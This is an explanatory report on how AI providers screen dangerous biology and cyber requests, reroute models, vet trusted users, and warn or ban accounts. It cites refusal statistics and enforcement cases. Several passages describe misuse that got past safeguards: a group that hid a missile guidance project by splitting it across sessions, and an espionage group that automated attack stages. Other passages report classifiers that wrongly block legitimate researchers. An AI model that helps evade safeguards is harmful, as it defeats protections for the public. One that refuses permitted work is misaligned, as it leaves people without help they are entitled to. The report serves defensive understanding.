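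Anthropic could release Fable 5 with very broad classifiers because a false positive meant only that the user got a somewhat weaker answer. Anthropic sent most biology and chemistry requests to Opus 4.8, whereas its earlier classifiers had blocked only a narrow set of questions about biological weapons. The arrangement is based on the assumption that a weaker model's answer would give a malicious expert less help.

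Anthropic reported that fewer than 5% of Fable 5 sessions involved a switch. On Sonnet 4.5, 0.05% of requests were refused. Fable's classifiers evidently intervened much more often, although the two figures are not directly comparable because a session can contain many requests.

In an external bug bounty lasting over 1,000 hours, nobody found a universal jailbreak for Fable 5. The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models, made progress towards one in a brief initial test. Anthropic thinks it is probably impossible to rule out universal jailbreaks completely and hopes to detect them before anyone uses them at scale.

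#### The current rules

Anthropic has since changed both the categories and the replacement models. Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable models* gives these rules for Fable 5, 5.1 and 5.2, as of late 2026:

| Type of request | What happens |
|---|---|
| Offensive cybersecurity, such as building exploits or malware | Opus 4.8 can answer |
| Much dual-use biology, such as virology, toxicology and drug design | Opus 5 can answer |
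| Some work on developing advanced language models | Opus 5 can answer |
| Attempts to extract the model's hidden reasoning | Blocked, with no replacement |

The replacement model has its own safeguards. Anthropic also runs classifiers on every request to Opus 5 and Opus 5.5, and may send flagged cybersecurity requests to Opus 4.8 instead. As a result, some requests get no answer from any of these models.

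The classifiers check everything the model reads, including files, search results and stored memories. A student's innocent question about an uploaded textbook could trigger a switch away from Fable because the book has a chapter on toxins. The flagged text stays in the conversation, so returning to Fable may cause another switch. Editing the earlier message often helps avoid this.

Developers sometimes have to pay for blocked requests. Anthropic charges for requests that its biology, distillation or model development classifiers block before any output, to discourage coordinated attacks on its safeguards. It says these classifiers had the lowest false positive rates of its classifiers as of September 2026. It does not charge for requests that other classifiers, such as those for cybersecurity, block before any output. If a classifier blocks a response partway through, the developer pays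 for the input and the text produced so far. An answer from the replacement model costs extra, although Anthropic gives a credit for reprocessing the conversation.

#### Narrowing the biology classifier

Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (7 August 2026) states that the company deliberately launched the model with almost all biology requests blocked. Waiting for a more precise classifier would have delayed the release by weeks or months for everyone. After the launch, Anthropic rewrote the constitution with more detailed exceptions for harmless uses, asked experts for comments, and retrained the classifier.

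In Anthropic's tests, the update cut switches to a weaker model on biology-related requests by about 85%. Fable 5 can now answer most questions about symptoms, laboratory results and school biology, but professional work in virology, toxicology and molecular design still goes to a weaker model. Anthropic updated its own services first, so developers on some cloud platforms got the update later.

### What outsiders found

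Google also documents fixed protections against cyberattacks and dangerous weapons. According to SecureBio's *Measuring Biosecurity Safeguard Effectiveness with BioTIER*, Gemini 3.1 Pro's refusals of dangerous biological requests rose by almost 30% within three months, after Google introduced refusals at the API level. SecureBio, a non-profit that works on biological risks, measured this with BioTIER, a test containing requests that a model should refuse and others that it should answer. The model remained just as willing to answer the permitted requests.

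OpenAI's screening became stricter too, but at some cost to harmless requests. OpenAI reports SecureBio's results for two of its models with their safeguards on:

| Model | Refused, of requests meant for refusal | Answered, of harmless requests |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 66.2% | 99% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 82.9% | 95.3% |

Out of 1,000 requests that it should refuse, Astra would answer 171, down from 338 for GPT-5.6 Sol. Out of 1,000 harmless requests, it would refuse 47, up from 10. Because dangerous questions are rare in ordinary use, the increase in mistaken refusals could affect many more people than the drop in harmful answers. The number affected depends on whether their questions resemble those in the test.

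OpenAI's own test of Astra's biology refusals, without the monitor, had a similar result. The model's safety score on severe requests rose from 0.943 to 0.998, while its score for not refusing harmless requests fell from 0.989 to 0.978.

Astra's 82.9% is still below the scores of the top models, which SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report* puts above 90%. But BioTIER does not directly measure how much dangerous information models reveal. An evasive answer counts as a refusal if a panel of models judges that it does not really address the request, and the answers that count as failures can vary greatly in risk.

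The results for Gemini suggest that blocking a larger share of dangerous requests does not always mean blocking a larger share of harmless ones. LatchBio, a biology software company, found something similar when it tested xAI's Grok 4.6, which detected malicious intent in biological work and did not refuse any harmless task. Other models, which relied more on separate moderation, often refused legitimate work such as designing cancer vaccines. SecureBio concludes that the trade-off is real but limited, and that a better definition of dangerous knowledge could probably reduce it.

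### Blocked researchers and trusted access

Fable 5's rerouting drew a backlash from AI researchers as soon as it became known, according to pharmaphorum's *Anthropic puts life sciences at heart of new AI model*. The objection is that people who study viruses or software flaws for a living are the most likely to ask detailed questions about them. These users pay for the most capable model but get a weaker one for the work where they need it most.

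The providers largely concede that their safeguards can hinder legitimate work. OpenAI acknowledges that its standard safeguards can create "high friction" for researchers doing beneficial work. In *Path to Astra* (2026), published two days before the model's release, it warned that its checks might stop legitimate security work and sometimes long-running tasks with no obvious connection to security.

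The standard safeguards prevent a lot of defensive work. Security teams often write a proof-of-concept exploit, a small program that confirms a flaw is real, before deciding which flaws to fix first. In OpenAI's own test, Astra completed 2.4% of tasks of this kind with standard safeguards and 92% under Daybreak Blue, the configuration for vetted defenders.

Anthropic argues that it often cannot tell good uses from bad by a request's wording and subject. Making a live vaccine, for example, requires growing the pathogen it protects against, and the blood pressure drug captopril came from research on toxic components of snake venom. Someone planning an attack can describe the same work as ordinary research, and Anthropic considers the possible harm severe enough to justify blocking legitimate requests along with malicious ones.

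Providers try to resolve this through trusted access, which checks the person as well as the message. They loosen some classifiers for users who can show who they are, what they work on and how they protect their accounts. Account security matters because an attacker who steals a vetted user's login also gets the looser safeguards.

#### OpenAI's programmes

OpenAI runs separate programmes for cybersecurity and biology. Organisations can apply to Trusted Access for Cyber on behalf of their teams, and individuals can apply after verifying their identity. Individual members must turn on Advanced Account Security to use Daybreak Blue. OpenAI first opened Astra's advanced cyber capabilities to a small group of testers and planned to expand access later.

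The biology programme is harder to join. OpenAI reserves it for selected institutions that have service agreements with the company, and considers their biosafety, security and planned work. An independent researcher or a small college without such an agreement would apparently not qualify.

Neither programme turns off monitoring or permits the highest-risk help. In a separate test of advanced cyber tasks beyond Daybreak Blue's intended scope, Astra fully completed only 3.5% of requests even with the programme enabled.

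OpenAI suggests that people outside the programmes narrow a blocked request to its defensive or safety purpose and leave out unnecessary technical details. A security team could ask how to fix a flaw without asking for a working exploit. OpenAI cautions that rewording a request does not change whether it is allowed.

#### Anthropic's programmes

Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* is for people whose security work Claude blocks, such as penetration testers, who attack a system with its owner's permission to find weaknesses. Developers who review code or patch known flaws do not need it. The program has had three levels of access since 6 October 2026.

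| | Defense Access | Red Team Access | Specialized Access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Work it allows | Incident response, malware analysis, confirming vulnerabilities | Authorised penetration testing, developing exploits | Authorised testing of critical systems, such as power grids |
| Who can apply | Organisations and individuals | Organisations | Organisations |
| Approved users | No default limit | Up to 75 | Up to 25 |
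| Target for a decision | Two days | Two weeks, but currently longer | None |

Individuals applying for Defense Access need a government photo ID and may have to take a live selfie. For Red Team Access, a testing firm needs proof such as a recognised accreditation or a recent credit for discovering a vulnerability. Smaller firms can instead show that they have been registered for a year, employ at least two certified testers and have done recent work for a client. Anthropic reviews applications for Specialized Access with the US government.

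At every level, Anthropic still prohibits mass destruction of data or devices, denial-of-service attacks, physical damage, extortion, election interference and any request with a stated malicious purpose. The classifiers may also block work that a member's level allows. The programme generally requires data retention, except for the internal work of organisations that Anthropic has already exempted.

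For biology, Anthropic offers the Life Sciences Verification Program, which gives professionals more permissive safeguards on its Mythos, Opus and Sonnet models. The program is new, and on 27 August 2026 Anthropic was still limiting biology and chemistry researchers to Opus models and had only just enrolled the first participants in an access programme planned with the US government. *Claude Mythos 5.2* now lists Anthropic's most capable model for biology and cybersecurity as available to vetted organisations through the verification programmes. Neither verification programme covers the Fable models, so approved scientists and security testers have to use another model to get the more permissive safeguards.

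Approval for the cyber programme covers only work on the organisation's own systems, so a developer must apply separately for each service it offers to customers. Anthropic accepts applications for services in which the developer's staff use Claude and review the results, and for some defensive products whose users cannot direct the model or see its raw output. As of autumn 2026, it does not accept applications for products that let customers prompt the model. An AI tutor for cybersecurity students would therefore have to work within the standard safeguards, even if its developer had been approved for its own work.

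## From flagged traffic to warnings, suspensions and bans

A classifier that blocks one request withholds only one answer, but if a provider decides that an account's traffic as a whole breaks its rules, the developer and every end user of the application can lose access to the model. OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft all describe warnings as part of their enforcement. They differ in how long a developer has to react and in whether they can act against one end user without affecting the others.

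### OpenAI

OpenAI's check for dangerous biology and chemistry sorts requests by risk, and a single high-risk request would not normally endanger a whole organisation's access. If an organisation sends such requests repeatedly, OpenAI returns an error and emails a warning. If the requests continue past a stated period, usually seven days, OpenAI cuts off the organisation's access to the model, so even its harmless requests to that model fail.

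OpenAI doesn't specify how many requests count as "repeatedly". A developer who gets the email can't tell how many more OpenAI would tolerate, and would have to avoid any more to be safe.

OpenAI can also act against a single end user. It may first delay that user's streamed responses while it runs more checks. The user sees a blank screen during the delay, so OpenAI suggests adding a loading spinner. If OpenAI is highly confident that the user has violated its policies, it blocks the user's safety identifier from its models entirely. Later requests with that identifier return an "identifier blocked" error. As of November 2026, OpenAI says it cannot unblock an individual identifier.

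This makes a mistake hard to correct. Suppose OpenAI blocks a student who was using the homework tutor to research the anthrax letters of 2001. The developer could let the student back in by assigning a new identifier. But OpenAI asks developers to stop blocked users from returning through new accounts, so it could easily mistake this for evasion. Raising the case with OpenAI's support team first would be safer.

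Providers can also act against accounts for reasons unrelated to biology. As of November 2026, OpenAI distinguishes between warnings, temporary suspensions and permanent closures. A warning alone does not restrict the account. It may concern harmful content, attempts to bypass safeguards, spam, misused API keys or "abnormal usage". A developer whose own prompts are all harmless could therefore get a warning because someone stole the application's key.

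#### Cybersecurity requests

OpenAI runs a separate process for its cybersecurity models. If suspicious activity passes a threshold, OpenAI may temporarily revoke access, and requests then fail with the code "cyber_policy". OpenAI also mentions a seven-day period for this process, but the period seems to mean something different here.

| | Biology and chemistry | Cybersecurity |
|---|---|---|
| Seven days | The usual time to stop the requests before losing access | Apparently the length of the restriction |
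| One user with an identifier | A block that OpenAI cannot currently undo | Temporary loss of access, after warnings and human review |
| No identifiers | The whole organisation can lose access | The whole organisation can lose access temporarily |

OpenAI does not directly state how long a cybersecurity restriction lasts, but it tells customers to contact support if they need access back "before the 7-day period ends". This suggests that the seven days start once access has been restricted. A security company that expected a week's notice before losing access could find its product already offline.

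#### One user among 10,000

Suppose the homework tutor has 10,000 students who each send 20 messages a week, and one of them keeps asking how to make a toxin more potent.

If the developer does not send safety identifiers, OpenAI sees 200,000 messages a week from one organisation. It can tell that some are dangerous, but not that the dangerous ones all come from the same student. It sends the warning to the developer, who has about a week to find the source. The moderation endpoint would be little help because it has no category for biology, so the developer would have to search the logs for keywords or run them through a guard model. If the developer doesn't find the student in time and the requests continue, all 10,000 students lose access to the model.

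If the developer does send identifiers, the dangerous requests all carry the same one. OpenAI can block that identifier while the other 9,999 students continue their homework. The developer looks up which account the identifier belongs to and closes it.

Identifiers reduce the risk to the organisation but do not remove it. If the blocked student opens a new account with another email address, the tutor will send a new identifier, and the student will look like a new person to OpenAI. OpenAI warns that the whole organisation can still lose access after repeated violations.

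Registration is therefore part of the protection. OpenAI recommends that users log in, perhaps with an existing account such as Gmail, and notes that asking for a credit card or ID card reduces the risk further. A tutoring service for children can hardly ask for a credit card, but it could accept only school-issued logins, which students can't easily replace.

Identifiers are optional and cost almost nothing to add, but a few mistakes can make them useless or worse:

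- Sending the same value for everyone. OpenAI's sample code contains the fixed identifier "user_123456". If a developer copied it unchanged, all 10,000 students would share one label, and a block on that label would presumably shut out all of them.
- Changing the value too often. The identifier has to stay the same for each user, or OpenAI cannot connect that user's requests. OpenAI accepts a session ID for visitors who have not logged in, but a visitor who starts a new session would get a new one.
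- Covering only one API. Identifiers do not carry over between APIs or sessions. If the tutor uses the Responses API for text and the Realtime API for speech, the developer has to send the same value to both. The Realtime API takes it in a header called "OpenAI-Safety-Identifier".
- Relying on the old "user" parameter, which the safety identifier has replaced, according to OpenAI's *How to Incorporate a Safety Identifier*.

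OpenAI tells developers to hash the username or email address so that they don't send identifying information. A plain hash gives limited privacy, because anyone with a list of email addresses can hash each one and look for matches. Adding a secret key before hashing prevents this. The developer also needs a way to match each hash to its account, or a notice about an identifier will be useless.

#### When OpenAI keeps no record

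OpenAI usually keeps logs for 30 days, so if its staff notice a suspicious pattern in the third week, they can read the logs from the first week to check whether the customer was attacking its own test server or someone else's. Under zero data retention, a reviewer may have counts and categories but not the conversations.

OpenAI therefore has to judge a doubtful request from a customer with zero data retention as it processes it, which is probably why it also blocks single cybersecurity requests from these customers. It may return the "cyber_policy" error after the response has begun to stream, leaving a partial answer on the user's screen. Account-level limits still apply to these customers, in addition to the blocks on single requests.

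Zero data retention also leaves a customer with less evidence for contesting a restriction. OpenAI's alerts about agents that move or destroy data normally include a short reason, but OpenAI leaves that field empty for requests under zero data retention. The customer will have to provide its own evidence. A law firm that also stores no conversations should at least keep the time, request ID, identifier and error code of every blocked request, none of which reveals what a client said.

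### Anthropic

Anthropic links API customers' warnings to "ongoing thresholds of violative behavior" across their entire account. In the homework tutor, one student who breaks the rules 200 times could therefore have the same effect as 200 students who each break them once. Anthropic suggests that customers send hashed user IDs, but it presents these as a way to trace violations and doesn't promise to limit its action to one user.

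A developer who disagrees with a warning can email Anthropic with the details. Anthropic may ban an account for repeated violations of its usage policy, for breaking its terms of service, or for being created from an unsupported country. The account holder has to log in to claude.ai with the banned account to reach the appeal form.

Anthropic can also put an organisation on hold because of "unusual activity" even if a member's own account is in good standing. The member sees the hold after logging in and can click "Request a review". Anthropic does not promise a decision by a set deadline, and its help page carries a notice that replies are slower than usual. A company whose staff accounts and production traffic belong to the same organisation should ask Anthropic in advance whether a hold would stop both.

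Banned users can still delete their accounts and can usually export their data, although Anthropic may restrict the export depending on the violation. Developers are safer keeping copies of their prompts and instructions outside their Anthropic accounts.

#### Bans, appeals and reversals

Between July and December 2025, Anthropic banned 1.45 million accounts, received 52,000 appeals and overturned 1,700 bans (Anthropic, 2026). Bans rose almost eightfold to 11.4 million in the following six months, according to figures updated on 23 July (Anthropic, 2026). Earlier reports from February 2025 (Anthropic, 2025) and August 2025 (Anthropic, 2025) allow a comparison of four periods.

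| Period | Bans | Appeals | Bans overturned | Appeals per 100 bans | Overturned per 100 appeals |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| July to December 2024 | 1.1 million | 36,000 | 1,500 | 3.3 | 4.2 |
| January to June 2025 | 690,000 | 35,000 | 1,000 | 5.1 | 2.9 |
| July to December 2025 | 1.45 million | 52,000 | 1,700 | 3.6 | 3.3 |
| January to June 2026 | 11.4 million | 398,000 | 42,000 | 3.5 | 10.6 |

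Appeals grew at about the same rate as bans, but reversals grew 25-fold. Anthropic may have made more mistakes as it banned more accounts, or it may have reviewed appeals more thoroughly or more generously.

The table leaves the error rate for bans very uncertain. If the 42,000 overturned bans were the only mistaken ones, 0.4% of the bans in the first half of 2026 were wrong. If Anthropic was wrong equally often about people who did not appeal, the rate was 10.6%, or about 1.2 million accounts. There is no good reason to believe either assumption. Someone who runs a network of fake accounts may not bother to appeal, which would make the true rate lower than 10.6%, but an innocent person who had barely used the account may not bother either. Anthropic also decides the appeals itself, so if it repeats a mistake on appeal, the ban is not counted as overturned. It probably also decides some appeals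 in a later period than the one in which they were filed.

The risk to a law-abiding customer is the share of law-abiding accounts that Anthropic bans. Anthropic does not give the number of law-abiding accounts alongside these figures, so even a perfect count of wrongful bans would give only the share of bans that were mistaken.

The figures are even less informative about developers, because Anthropic does not separate API accounts from accounts for its chat products. A person who signed up from an unsupported country counts the same as a company whose application served 10,000 students. Part of the increase may also come from a change in what Anthropic counts. In its two 2025 reports, Anthropic mentioned only violations of its usage policy next to the totals, while in 2026 it also listed its consumer terms, commercial terms and rules on supported regions.

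### Microsoft

Microsoft bases enforcement on Azure on patterns in an account's traffic. In July 2025, it described scoring that traffic by how often harmful content appears, how severe it is and whether the behaviour seems intentional. Repeated jailbreak attempts raise the score because they suggest intent. A class of students asking about battlefield injuries would probably score lower than one student who repeatedly tried to bypass the filter.

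Once Microsoft has reviewed the flagged material and confirmed that the abuse has passed a threshold, it takes these steps:

1. It informs the customer by email.
2. It usually gives the customer a chance to explain or fix the problem and to prevent it from happening again. Customers whose abuse is severe or recurring may not get this chance.
3. It may suspend or terminate access if the customer does not deal with the problem.

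As of May 2026, Microsoft also lists throttling, which limits how many requests a customer can make, among its possible restrictions. It may throttle or suspend either the account or the subscription in which it found the abuse. An Azure subscription can contain several applications, so suspending it could stop applications that had nothing to do with the problem. Microsoft may give the customer only a day to respond to a notice, compared with OpenAI's usual week. Powell (2025), in *Tracking ID Q_3X-BQ0 and Incident ID 690203503*, quoted a Microsoft notice listing the possible actions. Under that notice, a throttled customer had 24 hours to fix the problem before Microsoft went further, while in other cases Microsoft had already suspended the resource or the whole subscription. Bair (2026), in *Azure Foundry ImageGenAbuse AUP Issue*, reported a 24-hour suspension warning in March 2026 for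 a live image-generation service.

Customers exempt from human review get the same notices, but Microsoft warns that its detection may be less accurate for them, so they have more reason than other customers to make sure someone reads the emails.

The process can look different to a customer. In May, Le (2026) wrote in *Azure AI Foundry* about running a small batch of requests and learning that Azure had detected suspicious activity. Le deleted the deployments but then could not create new ones, and the block was still in place several days later. A moderator from Microsoft's external staff replied that the abuse detection system had blocked the resource and that changing the settings could not unblock it. Le would have to appeal, giving the subscription, the resource name and a short explanation of the work.

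Legitimate testing may also trigger a block. Nell (2025), in *OpenAI Access Blocked*, reported that Azure had blocked a company's resource while the team was testing various prompts. Microsoft unblocked it and adjusted the filtering, and a moderator confirmed this 19 days after the first message. OpenAI encourages developers to attack their own applications to find weaknesses, which means sending the kind of prompt that abuse monitoring is meant to detect. It would be sensible to run such tests in an Azure subscription separate from the live application's and to record when they took place.

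Azure developers can trace misuse to individual users by sending a user ID with each request and connecting a database for the results. Microsoft then gives each user an abuse score from 0 to 1 and shows how it changes over time. As of July 2025, the feature was available in only five Azure regions. Microsoft advises developers to check the score against other evidence before they throttle or suspend someone. Unlike OpenAI, Microsoft presents the score as information for the developer to act on and does not offer to block only the offending user.

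### When a provider suspends the wrong company

On Friday 17 April 2026, Anthropic cut off access to Claude for Belo, an Argentine financial technology company. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic nuked a company's access to Claude* (2026) reported that more than 60 accounts stopped working at once. Employees lost Claude, their conversation histories and the connections they had built to other software. Anthropic's email mentioned a violation of its usage policy without explaining what Belo had done, and the only way to appeal was a Google form.

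Belo got its accounts back after 15 hours. According to NDTV, the suspension was explained as a false positive. Belo's chief technology officer, Pato Molina, had complained on X, and his complaint spread widely. Tom's Hardware could not tell whether Anthropic reversed the decision because of the appeal or the bad publicity. Other users commented that they had been submitting the same form for months without result. Nobody has verified those comments, and most of the details about Belo come from Molina. Still, a small company without a large audience can't count on an answer in 15 hours.

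Employees used the accounts for their own work. If Anthropic had suspended an API account instead, the affected company's customers would have lost service as well. The incident shows that a provider can cut off an entire company by mistake and that the company may not learn why, though one incident can't show how often this happens.

The usual advice after such cases is to have a second provider ready. The developer has to test that provider's model and filters in advance, because the model will respond differently to the same prompts and the filters will block different things. The homework tutor might switch from Claude to an OpenAI model on Azure during a suspension and discover that Azure's default filter blocks half of its history lessons. A backup also does nothing about a real violation, since a student who misused the first model will probably try the same thing on the second.

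Running an open-weight model on the company's own servers removes the risk of suspension by a model provider. Maintaining the model takes money and staff, and it may be weaker, but it might be good enough as an emergency replacement for the simplest half of the work.

### Referral to police

A provider that finds evidence of a crime may report it as well as close the account. US law generally requires providers to report child sexual abuse material they know of. Anthropic sent 15,079 reports to the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children in the first half of 2026, and 12,614 of them came from matching uploads with known images. Providers have mostly decided for themselves whether to report threats of violence, and a case in Canada showed that this decision can have serious consequences.

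On 10 February 2026, an 18-year-old killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, six of them at the local secondary school, according to The New York Times (2026). OpenAI had banned the shooter's ChatGPT account eight months earlier and had not told the police.

Ann O'Leary, OpenAI's vice president of global policy, explained the decision in a letter to Canada's AI minister on 26 February. O'Leary (2026) wrote that an automated system had detected the account in June 2025 and that people had then reviewed it. The reviewers decided that the user had broken the usage policy but found no "credible and imminent planning" of violence, which OpenAI required before it would go to the police.

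Fortune (2026), citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that about a dozen employees had debated whether to alert the authorities. According to The Next Web (2026), some of them recommended doing so, but OpenAI's leadership overruled them.

The ban also failed to keep the shooter off ChatGPT. After the police released the shooter's name, OpenAI discovered that the same person had used a second account. Its system for recognising people who return after a ban had missed it.

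#### What OpenAI changed

OpenAI now considers a referral even when a user has not discussed the target, means and timing of an attack. Mental health and behavioural experts also help it assess difficult cases. O'Leary wrote that under the new criteria, OpenAI would have referred the account it banned in June 2025.

OpenAI apparently began work on these looser criteria before the shooting, though after it had closed the account. News reports often present them as a response to the shooting, but O'Leary said only 16 days after it that the work dated from "several months ago". It is not clear whether anyone reviewed old cases when the rules changed. A review might have alerted the police to this one in time.

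In the letter, OpenAI also promised to set up a direct contact point for Canadian police, to get better at detecting people who return after a ban, and to periodically review the thresholds at which its automated systems flag potential violence. In April, OpenAI described two ways of involving someone other than the police. If a child shows signs of acute distress, it may notify parents who have linked their account to the child's, and it planned to let adults name a trusted contact.

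Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, apologised in April for not alerting the police. David Eby, the premier of British Columbia, called the apology necessary but "grossly insufficient", and has argued for a national threshold for reporting. The Next Web pointed out that OpenAI had made all its changes voluntarily and that Canada had no law requiring AI companies to report threats. Victims' families filed seven lawsuits against OpenAI in April, and The New York Times reported 30 more from survivors in early September. The plaintiffs argue that OpenAI should have called the police when it closed the account, and courts may now rule on that question.

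#### Why the threshold is difficult to set

A low threshold for referring users to the police causes harms that are easy to overlook after a tragedy. ChatGPT has hundreds of millions of users, and very few of them are planning to kill anyone. To get a sense of scale from invented figures, suppose that 50 out of 500 million users are, and that a provider refers 90% of them to the police, along with one in 100,000 of the rest. The police would receive 45 reports about real plans and about 5,000 about people who were writing fiction, venting or unwell. Armed officers would show up at some of those people's homes, and others might stop telling a chatbot, or anyone else, about violent thoughts.

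However, people had read the Tumbler Ridge account's conversations, and some were worried enough to want to call the police. A rule for cases that experienced reviewers already find alarming would produce far fewer false reports than a lower threshold for the automated system. That is a strong argument for letting reviewers refer a case even when the plan isn't specific, which is roughly what OpenAI now does.

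#### What this means for applications built on an API

OpenAI's new criteria concern conversations with ChatGPT. OpenAI may know even less about a person who makes a threat through an application built on its API. It can use a safety identifier to see that messages came from the same user, but the identifier is hashed to hide who that user is. Under zero data retention, OpenAI may not have the messages either. The developer may be the only one who can give the police the user's name, email address or school.

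The homework tutor's developer should therefore decide in advance what to do if a student describes a plan to attack a classmate. Someone has to read such messages, including at weekends, and decide whether to call the police, the school or a parent. The developer should get legal advice on what it may disclose in an emergency in each country where it has users. Only blocking the student's account would repeat OpenAI's decision of June 2025.

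### Responding to a warning

Developers can best prepare by making sure that someone will see a warning. Providers send notices by email, often to the address used to open the account, which may belong to a founder who has left or to an accounts department that looks only for invoices. Developers can use a shared address that several people check, and set alerts for "identifier blocked", "cyber_policy" and HTTP 403 errors. OpenAI also lets developers route notices about individual safety identifiers into their own support system.

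When a warning arrives, these steps should come in roughly this order:

1. Find the deadline and the scope. The notice may concern one user, one model, one Azure resource or the whole organisation. The clock probably started when the provider sent the email, not when somebody opened it.

2. Check for a stolen key. If the provider has recorded traffic that does not appear in the application's own logs, someone else may be using the account. Revoke the key and issue a new one before looking for a guilty user who may not exist.

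3. Save the evidence. Logs that delete themselves after seven days could disappear during the investigation. Copy the relevant ones to a place that few people can access. Images that may show child sexual abuse are an exception, because copying them can be a crime, and they need the separate reporting procedure.

4. Stop the traffic. If the source is one user, suspend that user and watch for new accounts from the same person. If the developer can't find the source, it can switch off the feature most likely to be responsible, such as open-ended chemistry questions, while the search continues. Losing one feature for a few days is better than losing the model.

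5. Fix the cause. A single abusive student may call for safety identifiers and stricter registration. If hundreds of ordinary students are triggering the warning, the cause is more likely to be the application's own prompt or a classifier that misreads the subject.

6. Answer the provider, even if the warning was justified. For an appeal, OpenAI asks for the user and organisation IDs, the reason the decision seems wrong, the dates of any unauthorised access and the steps taken so far. The appeal should go through the link in the notification email, because a suspension and a closure may have separate links. Passwords and full card numbers don't belong in it.

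A useful answer is short and specific. The tutor's developer might write that 43 requests between 3 and 5 November came from one student account, that it closed the account on 6 November, and that it now sends safety identifiers and accepts only school logins. A reviewer can check each of these claims against the provider's records, which isn't possible with a general assurance that the company takes safety seriously.

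If the provider restricts access anyway, opening a new account to get around it is likely to make matters worse, since providers look for banned customers who return. The developer can instead switch to its tested backup, tell its users that some features are unavailable, and continue the appeal with the original account.

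## Harmful uses that moderation does not catch

A provider can warn or ban users only after noticing their misuse, and some serious misuse is hard to notice. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), which covers activity the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026, describes one such case. In May 2026, Anthropic discovered that a researcher in a country it does not serve had exchanged thousands of messages with Claude over several weeks, planning experiments on how bird flu adapts to mammals. The messages concerned study design, data analysis and editing, which a filter for hate or violence is not designed to flag.

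### Subjects without a category

General moderation endpoints check for text that is offensive or openly illicit, but much harmful text is neither. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) describes a network of accounts that posed as a dating agency to defraud young men in Indonesia. Messages in a romance scam are mostly friendly, and none of the thirteen categories on OpenAI's endpoint covers deception, so they would probably pass unless they turned sexual.

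The supporting tasks are even more ordinary. OpenAI's *June 2026 Threat Report* (2026) describes an influence operation whose operators invented American and Chinese immigrant personas to encourage an influencer who criticised the US. They also had ChatGPT extract usernames, remove hyperlinks and format data for worksheets, which many office workers might also ask it to do.

Pathogen research and software exploits have no category either. A request about them can fall under "illicit" if it mentions a crime, but a scientist's request usually doesn't mention one. In one of Anthropic's cases, a customer of an unauthorised reseller used Claude Opus 5 to draft, in about an hour, a complete grant application for work on orthopoxviruses, the genus that includes the smallpox virus. The stated aim was to weaken a virus by removing a gene that helps it evade the immune system. Anthropic points out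 that the same knowledge could also help someone preserve or strengthen that ability.

Providers run separate classifiers for these subjects, but these also have limits, and Opus 5's did not block the grant application. In two other cases, researchers used Claude to redesign toxins and venom molecules, and Anthropic's biological classifier largely did not impede them. This was by design, because Anthropic built the classifier to keep novices away from known weapons with catastrophic potential, and these researchers were working on new compounds that could become either painkillers or poisons.

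Providers also tend to add new categories after the misuse has happened. Anthropic recently launched classifiers for high-yield explosives and weapons development, and its report describes six cases of conventional weapons work that the company had already investigated. Some of that work would be hard to cover with any useful category. One Russian buyer used Claude to request price quotes, look up suppliers and draft tender documents for goods with military uses, and Anthropic concedes that each request seemed mundane.

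A homework tutor limited to the school syllabus doesn't need a moderation category for export fraud, but a general-purpose assistant has no such limit to exclude those requests.

### Harmless requests that add up

OpenAI's threat model for GPT-6 Astra covers harmful projects that users assemble from permissible steps spread across products, tools, sessions and accounts. OpenAI therefore assesses cybersecurity risk at the level of an operation or campaign, whereas a content filter usually judges a single message or conversation.

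A group in northern Yemen used Claude to write guidance software for rockets and missiles, with one instance of the model writing code, another doing research and a third reviewing the code. Anthropic's safeguards blocked many of the requests, but others got through because the group hid the software's purpose and divided the work so that no single session showed the whole project. The group test-fired a guided rocket, apparently without success, and within hours asked Claude why it had failed.

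A count of suspicious requests may not identify the worst users either. *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026) analysed 832 accounts that Anthropic had banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. It sorted each account's activity into standard attack techniques and gave each account a risk score from 0 to 100. The number of techniques was only weakly related to the score (a correlation of 0.27, where 1 would be perfect). The one group that scored 100, a cyber espionage operation exposed in November 2025, had used 30 techniques, but dozens of medium-risk accounts had each used about as many. The group was exceptional because it had built software that let Claude carry out successive stages of an attack with little human direction.

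#### Linking conversations

Providers try to recover the missing context by connecting what a user does at different times. OpenAI's "safety context" safeguard combines warning signs from separate conversations. Its published tests cover self-harm and violence, where often no single message reveals the user's intent. For biology and cybersecurity, OpenAI can escalate an account that passes a risk threshold to a deeper automated review and sometimes to a person. It may act on dual-use requests it would otherwise tolerate if they form a pattern, such as repeated attempts to chain exploits. The consequences include stricter blocking and an invitation to apply for trusted access.

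In its investigations, Anthropic has used both its abuse-monitoring summaries and Clio, a tool that finds patterns across large numbers of conversations.

All of this depends on knowing which conversations belong together, and accounts do not reliably show that. The account behind the orthopoxvirus application was a relay that served more than a dozen unrelated customers and exchanged tens of thousands of messages within days. By contrast, Anthropic's investigators found that the group behind a Russian project to build a swarm of attack drones had nine accounts and used eight of them only for ordinary freelance work.

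Some projects also never appear in full on any one provider's systems. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026) notes that people may use different companies' models at different stages of an operation. Providers can share findings, as Anthropic says it did in several of these cases, but only after one of them has noticed something.

The developer may be better placed than the provider to detect harmful use that spans many prompts. A tutoring company with school logins can tell which questions come from the same student and review them over a whole term. However, many schools would reasonably refuse to let the company keep children's questions that long for this purpose.

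### The same help for defenders and attackers

Some requests are useful or dangerous depending only on who makes them. For example, a proof-of-concept exploit helps an attacker as much as a security team. OpenAI measured how many tasks of this kind its models would complete for ordinary users and for vetted defenders with Daybreak Blue. It made the same comparison for cyber red-teaming.

| Task | GPT-5.6 Sol, standard | GPT-5.6 Sol, Daybreak Blue | GPT-6 Astra, standard | GPT-6 Astra, Daybreak Blue |
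|---|---|---|---|---|
| Creating proof-of-concept exploits | 5% | 90% | 2.4% | 92% |
| Cyber red-teaming | 8% | 66% | 7.4% | 76.9% |

Astra is much better at hacking than Sol. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that Astra succeeded on 39% of hard challenges involving real software and hardware, compared with 17% for Sol, though neither model solved any challenge in the most difficult group. Yet under standard access, Astra completed 2.4% of OpenAI's exploit tasks, fewer than Sol did. That score reflects what OpenAI makes available to the public, since the model still has the ability and screening determines who can use it.

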